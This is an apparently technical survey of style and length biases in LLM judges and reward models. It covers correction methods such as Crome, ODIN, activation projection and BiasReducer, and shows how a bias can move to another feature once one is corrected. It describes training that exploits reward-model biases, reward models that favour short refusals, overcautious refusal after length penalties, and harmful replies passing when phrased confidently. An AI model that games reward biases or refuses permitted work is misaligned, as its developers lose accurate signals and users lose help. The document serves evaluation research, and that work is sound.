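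### Checking that the judge still notices substance

A judge that gives everything the same score is unaffected by style but can't tell good ideas from weak ones, so SciStyleBench uses three measures. The Style Bias Index is the average absolute difference between the scores for a restyled idea and a plain paraphrase of it, so lower is better. This index also includes the judge's ordinary noise. The Substance Recognition Rate is how often the judge scores a better idea above a weaker version, for example one with a logical flaw. The Adversarial Win Rate is how often the judge scores a good idea in plain language above a weak one in persuasive language.

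The results for one judge, OpenReviewer, show why all three measures are necessary. When it also received background papers from the same field, its bias index was only 0.078, but it had stopped distinguishing between ideas at all and never scored the better one higher on either of the other two measures.

Ji and colleagues compared several corrections. In one, they told the judge to consider the influence of style before scoring. In another, a large model wrote the judge a description of each idea's style and advice on how to discount it. In the last, a small model that they had trained for the task wrote these descriptions. The figures are averages over four general-purpose judges, with and without background papers.

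| Method | Style bias (lower is better) | Recognises substance | Prefers substance to polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.566 | 50.4% | 55.4% |
| Told to consider style | 0.581 | 55.1% | 57.1% |
| Style notes from a large model | 0.999 | 56.0% | 85.3% |
| Style notes from the trained model | 0.501 | 75.9% | 89.9% |

The judges overcorrected for style when they were given notes from the large model. They usually preferred a good plain idea to a weak polished one, so the notes look successful if you read only the last column. But the judges' scores for the same idea in different styles moved further apart.

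The trained model did best on average, but the drop in average style bias came from the two smaller judges. For the two larger judges, Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek-V3.2, style bias rose in five of six comparisons. The model was also trained on the same kinds of rewriting that the benchmark uses, so it may do less well on ordinary text.

A general instruction to consider style hardly helped here, while Yin and colleagues' more specific warnings often did. The judges and tasks also differed, so naming the bias may not explain the difference. In some of Yin and colleagues' tests with Claude Opus 4.6, asking about "any systematic bias" worked about as well as naming the bias, but in others it didn't. For length, it raised accuracy from 94.0% to only 94.8%, compared with 98.6% for the specific question.

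Even small changes in scores can affect decisions. Restyling changed 4.6% of the places in a top five and 15.9% of those in a top 30, which matters if only the top ideas get funding. A safety team that uses a judge to choose which replies people will read has the same problem, because no one may ever check a harmful reply that drops off the list.

### Choosing a correction

An evaluator can adapt the three SciStyleBench measures to safety by restyling replies without changing their content, planting known harms in other replies, and pairing polished harmful replies with plain safe ones. The evaluator should run all three tests before and after a correction, since it can improve the result on one test and worsen the result on another.

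| Correction | Where it suits | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust for length and formatting | Many comparisons between models whose styles vary from reply to reply | Padding still raises the score, or a model loses credit for needed warnings |
| Strip formatting | Replies in plain prose, where layout carries no meaning | People can no longer follow the steps, table or code |
| Rewrite in one style | Replies that differ in tone and fluency | People label the rewrite differently from the original |
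| Extract claims | Factual advice and long reports | Conditions, warnings or planted errors disappear from the list |
| Separate content and style scores | Evaluations that need to report both | The content score moves when only the style changes |
| Ask specific questions | A written policy with known types of harm | People find harmful replies that pass every question |
| Warn the judge about a bias | A bias that the evaluator can predict, such as trust in fake citations | The judge rejects polished answers that are right |
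| Self-debiasing | Work where a second pass is affordable | The judge defends its errors, or reverses correct verdicts |
| Add notes about style | A judge that the evaluator can't retrain but can test thoroughly | Scores for the same content in different styles move further apart |

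## Correcting reward models and checking that the bias has not moved

While adjusting an evaluation only changes how people read the scores, correcting a reward model changes what the next language model learns, because training exploits any remaining biases. Developers can correct it by changing its training data, giving it separate outputs for quality and length, or editing it after training. All of these can reduce a known bias, but the language model may then learn to exploit a different one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem.

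### Changing the training data

To reduce length bias, Singhal and colleagues balanced the preference data so that longer answers won only half the time, but one of their reward models became barely better than chance.

Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, adds artificial pairs instead. For each question, a language model lists the qualities that a good answer needs, such as accuracy, then rewrites existing answers to be better or worse on one of them. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. These rewrites also change length and style, so Crome attaches some of the same pairs to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. For example, a careful answer and a careless one about storing rice are equally useless to someone who asked about bicycle tyres. If *Δ* is the difference between the two scores, each tie adds this to the training loss:

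*−½ [ log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ) ]*

The expression is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. The reward model therefore has a higher loss when it favours the longer or tidier answer and neither answer is relevant.

The main advantage of this approach is that nobody has to list the superficial features in advance. The researchers also tried making ties by paraphrasing answers, but they warn that a paraphrase can accidentally change the content. Using an unrelated question avoids that risk. However, the approach requires a large set of generated data and a newly trained reward model.

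Crome's highest score on RewardBench was 87.8%, for a reward model based on the language model Gemma-2-9B. With the same base model, ordinary training scored 81.2%, and RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs, scored 82.5%. Crome's lead was larger on the safety questions, where it scored 87.1%, compared with 77.5% for ordinary training and 74.7% for RRM. But Crome did worse than RRM on difficult chat questions in three of six comparisons.

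The researchers also used Crome to pick the best of several replies to harmful requests. It picked fewer harmful replies than the other reward models did, and it picked refusals of harmless requests about as often.

The tie labels still need checking when a reward model is trained to judge safety. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous even as an answer to a question about bicycle tyres, so labelling them as tied with a refusal wrongly trains the model to treat the two as equally good. Crome's safety results suggest that this did little harm overall, but the average could hide a problem with particular kinds of request.

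Changing the data can also create a new bias. Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2026 method that reweighted preference pairs to improve results on RM-Bench. The reward model's accuracy on the Easy comparisons for harmless requests fell by 44 points. The method had given less weight to pairs in which a long helpful answer beat a short refusal, and the model apparently learned to favour short refusals.

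### Separate outputs for length and quality

ODIN, a method that Chen, Zhu and colleagues published in 2024, gives the reward model two outputs, one for length and one for quality. Training pushes the length output to follow the reply's length and the quality output to be unrelated to it, while the sum of the two has to predict people's choices. The developer then discards the length output, so a reply that scores 2 for quality and 1 for length gets a reward of 2 when the language model is trained.

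Lamparth and colleagues report that this correction brought the correlation between length and the quality score close to zero and largely preserved accuracy. The resulting language models also did better than others at the same reply length.

Later tests of ODIN by Bu and colleagues were less favourable. Separating the outputs more than doubled the errors on questions where people wanted the longer answer. The language model trained with ODIN won 28% of comparisons against one trained with the ordinary reward and lost 31%. Its replies were shorter in this test (206 tokens against 261), whereas the original comparison held length equal, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

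Bu and colleagues did better by keeping the length output and letting its weight depend on the question. Their model won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%, and its replies were still shorter than those of the model trained on the ordinary reward. Some questions need long answers, so a correction that treats length as always irrelevant will remove some real quality.

### Removing a direction from the activations

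Fein and colleagues correct a reward model without retraining it. Just before the model produces a score, it represents the reply as a long list of numbers, *h*. The researchers average *h* over verbose correct answers and over concise correct answers, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, *p*, that separates verbose answers from concise ones. They then remove the part of each reply's *h* that lies along it:

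*h′ = h − α (p · h) p*

Here *p · h* measures how far the reply extends along *p*, and *α* sets the strength of the correction. They used *α* = 1 in nearly all their experiments.

To illustrate the effect, suppose *h* has only two numbers and averages (4, 6) for verbose answers and (1, 2) for concise ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so *p* = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose also that the score is twice the first number plus the second.

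| Reply | *h* | Score before | *p · h* | *h′* | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | (3, 1) | 7 | 2.6 | (1.44, −1.08) | 1.8 |
| Long and wrong | (4, 4) | 12 | 5.6 | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.8 |

The long wrong answer, which won before the correction, now loses. But the projection removes everything that lies along *p*, so if verbose answers also tend to contain more useful detail, it removes some of the reward for that detail too.

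In tests on five reward models, removing the length direction narrowed the accuracy gap between concise and verbose answers without lowering accuracy on the concise ones. It worked both for the older model that favoured long answers and for newer ones that penalised them.

The researchers found the direction for hedging by comparing answers that were identical except for a hedge. After the correction, every model preferred direct wording on questions it had ranked correctly and hedged wording on questions it had got wrong. A developer would want this pattern, since it suggests the models had some information about their own uncertainty that the penalty for hedging had hidden.

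This method also worked on a bias towards answers in a particular position, but not on deference to an answer the user suggests or a preference for the style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues think that these two biases are more entangled with quality and with one another. For example, agreeing with the user is often correct, so there may be no single direction that contains only the unwanted deference.

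Shinoda and colleagues edit individual neurons instead. For each of five style features, they find the neurons whose activity follows the feature most closely and hold them at their median values. This affects fewer than 2% of neurons and has few side effects, but the gains were small. On RM-Bench's Hard comparisons, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for one reward model and fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for the other.

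For comparison, they tried a method by Huang and colleagues that estimates how reward changes with length and subtracts the estimate. This raised the second model's Hard accuracy to 80.1% but lowered its accuracy on Easy comparisons, where the better reply has the more elaborate style, from 88.4% to 59.6%. The correction had created a preference for plain replies, which anyone looking only at the Hard score would have missed.

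### Choosing a correction for each set of replies

A reward model may depend on length in one setting and on confidence in another. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) therefore prepare several corrections in advance and choose among them for each new set of replies. Their method covers seven features: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. It has three steps:

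1. Learn how the reward model represents each feature. The training uses natural differences between replies and, for most features, rewrites that add or remove the feature.
2. Find the direction *C* in *h* that varies with the feature, and reduce the weight that the reward gives to it.
3. For the new replies, rank the features by how strongly the scores vary with each one and how much its correction would change them. Apply the top correction, or combine up to four.

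If the reward is *w · h* plus a constant, the second step replaces the weights *w* with

*w′ = w − s [ (w · C) / (C · C) ] C*

where *s* is the strength. With *s* = 1, this gives the same scores as removing the direction *C* from *h*. In the two-number example, it changes the weights from (2, 1) to (0.8, −0.6). With *s* = 0.5 the weights would be (1.4, 0.2), and the long wrong answer would still win by 6.4 to 4.4. BiasReducer uses the strength that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on ordinary preference data within a fixed limit.

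The third step doesn't require anyone to say which replies are better. With only 200 examples, BiasReducer selected the same features as with the full set in 97% of trials.

One of the three benchmarks was a new set called Arena-StyleConflict. The researchers built it from 140,000 human votes on Arena, keeping 1,000 pairs in which the person had chosen the shorter reply and the other reply was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much formatting. Five reward models' preferences matched the human choice on an average of 32.8% of these pairs. Combining several corrections raised this to 50.8%, while the better of two retraining methods reached only 37.6%. On RM-Bench's Hard safety comparisons, the average rose from 84.7% to 89.8%.

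These benchmarks are good at exposing a preference for elaborate replies, but a reward model that always chose the shorter reply would score 100% on Arena-StyleConflict. The 50.8% is also close to chance. The limit on lost accuracy gives some protection against overcorrection, because people prefer the longer reply in many ordinary pairs. A developer should still test the edited model on pairs where the longer reply is better.

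Liu and colleagues also trained two small language models with one of the edited rewards. With Llama-3.2-3B, replies averaged 291 words instead of 318, judged quality was almost the same (4.01 and 4.02 out of 10), and the sycophancy score fell from 0.11 to 0.03. Sycophancy also fell in the other model, from 0.08 to 0.04.

This need not contradict the finding that deference resists a linear correction, even though BiasReducer's edits are linear too, because the tests measured different things. Fein and colleagues checked whether a reward model favoured a wrong answer that the user had suggested. In the BiasReducer test, another language model judged sycophancy in ordinary replies, which had little of it to begin with.

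The main results of this retraining test leave out confidence and factual accuracy. Both got worse when Lamparth and colleagues applied a simpler correction.

### When shorter answers became less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method. The language model writes several replies to each prompt, four in this case, and learns from how each one scores relative to the group's average. The score was

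*reward − c × (number of tokens / 100)*

The reward came from Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the models that had penalised hedging. The researchers set the length penalty *c* to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four models at each setting, for 600 steps each.

They then measured the length of the model's replies to new prompts. They also asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 1,000 trivia questions without answer options, for which it also had to estimate the probability that its answer was right. To measure sycophancy, they questioned the model's answers and counted how often it abandoned a correct one.

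| | Before training | No penalty | *c* = 4 | *c* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers abandoned | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The stronger penalty shortened replies by 17% and left multiple-choice accuracy unchanged, but accuracy on the open questions fell by 15 points and stated confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right. A developer who checked only reply length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed both problems. Sycophancy did not clearly change.

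The model became more overconfident mainly because it was wrong more often. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 24 points without a penalty and by 43 points with the stronger penalty. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 points of that 19-point increase.

The model trained without a penalty had almost the same accuracy and confidence as the original, so the penalty must have caused the damage. The size of the damage is less certain. The 95% interval for trivia accuracy was 53% to 58% without a penalty and 29% to 52% with the stronger penalty. At *c* = 4, the changes in accuracy and confidence were too small to detect reliably with only four models.

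Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty redirected training from length to confidence. Hedges add words and lower the reward, so they are easy to cut. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test whether the reward model's preference for confidence drove the change. A strong penalty might instead have damaged the model's ability to answer open questions. They also used only one reward model, one starting model and one set of training prompts, and didn't check whether the trained models refused more questions.

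The side effect may differ in other settings. When Miao and colleagues used the same kind of penalty with other models, the remaining problem was overcautious refusal, though they didn't compare refusals with those of a model trained without the penalty. So a developer can't assume that checking confidence is enough.

### Why a fixed set of replies is not enough

Most tests of a corrected reward model use replies that already exist. Training with the reward model produces new replies, and their features depend partly on what the starting model tends to write. If the starting model's shorter replies are usually more confident, rewarding brevity will also make replies more confident.

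Lamparth and colleagues prove that this can defeat any test on a fixed set of replies. In a simplified version of their example, the reward is the sum of length, confidence and true quality, and the correction removes length. Each feature has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the starting model's replies. After training, the correction has changed the averages by

*change in confidence = −r(length, confidence) / λ*

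*change in quality = −r(length, quality) / λ*

where *r* is the correlation between two features in the starting model's replies, and *λ* is again the penalty for moving away from that model. With *λ* = 1, four starting models could give these results:

| *r*(length, confidence) | *r*(length, quality) | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
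| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better quality, but more confidence |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward, the correction and the test replies are the same in every row, so any test on those replies gives the same result in all four rows, even if the tester knows the true quality of each reply. Adding more measures to the test doesn't help, because the missing information is about the starting model.

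The proof assumes that the test replies come from somewhere other than the starting model. If they are samples from that model, a developer can estimate the outcome of training by giving more weight to the replies that training would favour. This estimate is unreliable when the starting model rarely writes such replies, because the sample will contain few of them.

Fixed tests can still help a developer discard poor corrections with little effort, but they cannot establish that a correction works. In an experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, ten reward models' accuracy on RewardBench correlated with the results of using them at 0.75 when they picked the best of several replies and at 0.61 when they trained a language model.

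Huang and colleagues' length correction shows how a good result on a fixed measure can mislead. When Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models, the average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.32 to 0.04 across replies to different prompts. But it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, among replies to the same prompt, which are the ones a reward model compares when it picks the best reply. With the correction, the AllenAI reward model's accuracy when choosing the best of 64 answers to maths questions fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

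The projection method did better in the same tests. On general prompts, the replies it chose beat the uncorrected model's choices for four of the five reward models, with win rates of 51.5% to 54.4%. For the AllenAI model, the win rate was 46.2%. Lamparth and Fein worked on both papers, so this comparison is not independent, although it does include that failure of their own method.

### What published corrections leave unmeasured

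Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on correcting biases in preference training. In five, the correction made the results worse in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes only from the new tests of Huang's method and the projection. Another twelve, including ODIN and Crome, reported better results after training or selection but didn't measure enough other features to rule out that the bias had moved to one of them. The remaining thirteen didn't measure the correction's own effect on the quality of the replies. None of the 30 measured how confident the resulting replies were.

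The survey concludes that developers can't yet tell which corrections worked without side effects. It doesn't show that most corrections fail, because the twelve with better results may all be successes, and the survey applies a standard that the researchers had only just proposed.

The standard has limits. It counts any change in another superficial feature as substitution, even a welcome one such as less overconfidence. It relies on averages, so it can miss a model that becomes too confident on some topics and too cautious on others. It also requires a measure of true quality, which developers can only approximate. In the GRPO experiment, for example, using multiple-choice accuracy alone would have led to the wrong conclusion.

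Most importantly, even a thorough check can show only that the bias hasn't moved to the features the developer chose to measure. An audit by Wang and colleagues, which Lamparth and colleagues cite, found that Skywork-Llama-8B rewards invented quotations from named officials and triple spaces between words. Few people would have thought to check for triple spaces.

### A checking procedure

The following procedure combines the advice from *Reward Bias Substitution* with the matched pairs that a safety reward needs:

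1. Before training, list the features to measure. Include at least length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness.
2. Test the original and corrected reward models on fixed replies, and record how widely their scores are spread as well as how accurate they are.
3. Train a language model with each reward, using the same settings and several random seeds. If this costs too much, have the starting model write many replies to each prompt and let each reward model choose the best.
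4. Repeat the comparison with a starting model from a different family.
5. Measure all the listed features on new prompts. Judge correctness from known answers, or with a judge that doesn't share the reward model's grading criteria.
6. If correctness falls, try the correction at lower strengths.

A correction can shrink the spread of a reward model's scores without changing which reply ranks higher. Halving the spread has the same effect on training as doubling the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The new model may then look less biased only because it has learned less.

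Choosing among existing replies takes less compute than training, but it can't reveal behaviours that the starting model doesn't already have. It's a sensible first test, and a developer should follow it with at least a short training run before using the corrected reward on an important model.

For a safety reward, the developer should also measure false negatives on matched pairs. A reward model gives scores instead of verdicts, so the developer can count a false negative whenever a harmful reply scores higher than a refusal of the same request. The developer takes harmful replies that people have labelled, rewrites each in a confident or apologetic tone without changing the content, and calculates the false-negative rate for both versions. The pairs in the second test must come from the newly trained models, which may express harmful content in ways that the old replies don't cover.

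The table shows an invented result for a correction that removes length bias. In the upper part, both reward models score the same fixed replies. In the lower part, each column describes a language model trained with that column's reward model.

| | Original reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed replies** | | |
| Correlation between length and reward | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Correct answer scores higher | 78% | 79% |
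| False negatives, plain harmful replies | 4% | 4% |
| False negatives, same replies in a confident tone | 7% | 6% |
| **Replies from the newly trained models** | | |
| Mean length (words) | 320 | 210 |
| Correct answers | 71% | 63% |
| Mean stated confidence | 76% | 85% |
| Correct answers abandoned when questioned | 22% | 23% |
| False negatives, plain harmful replies | 4% | 5% |
| False negatives, same replies in a confident tone | 7% | 16% |

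On the first test, the correction removes the correlation with length and nothing else gets worse. After training, replies are shorter as intended, but the model gives fewer correct answers and its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 22 points instead of 5. The corrected reward catches plain harmful replies about as well as before but misses more than twice as many confident ones, so further training could teach the model to present harmful advice with more certainty.

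The developer should reject this version of the correction and try it at a quarter, half and three-quarters of its strength. If one of those improves correctness over the original reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, length probably provided useful information, and the developer needs a correction that keeps credit for necessary detail. Correcting for confidence as well might help, but the developer would have to train again and repeat every measurement, because the second correction could also move the bias.
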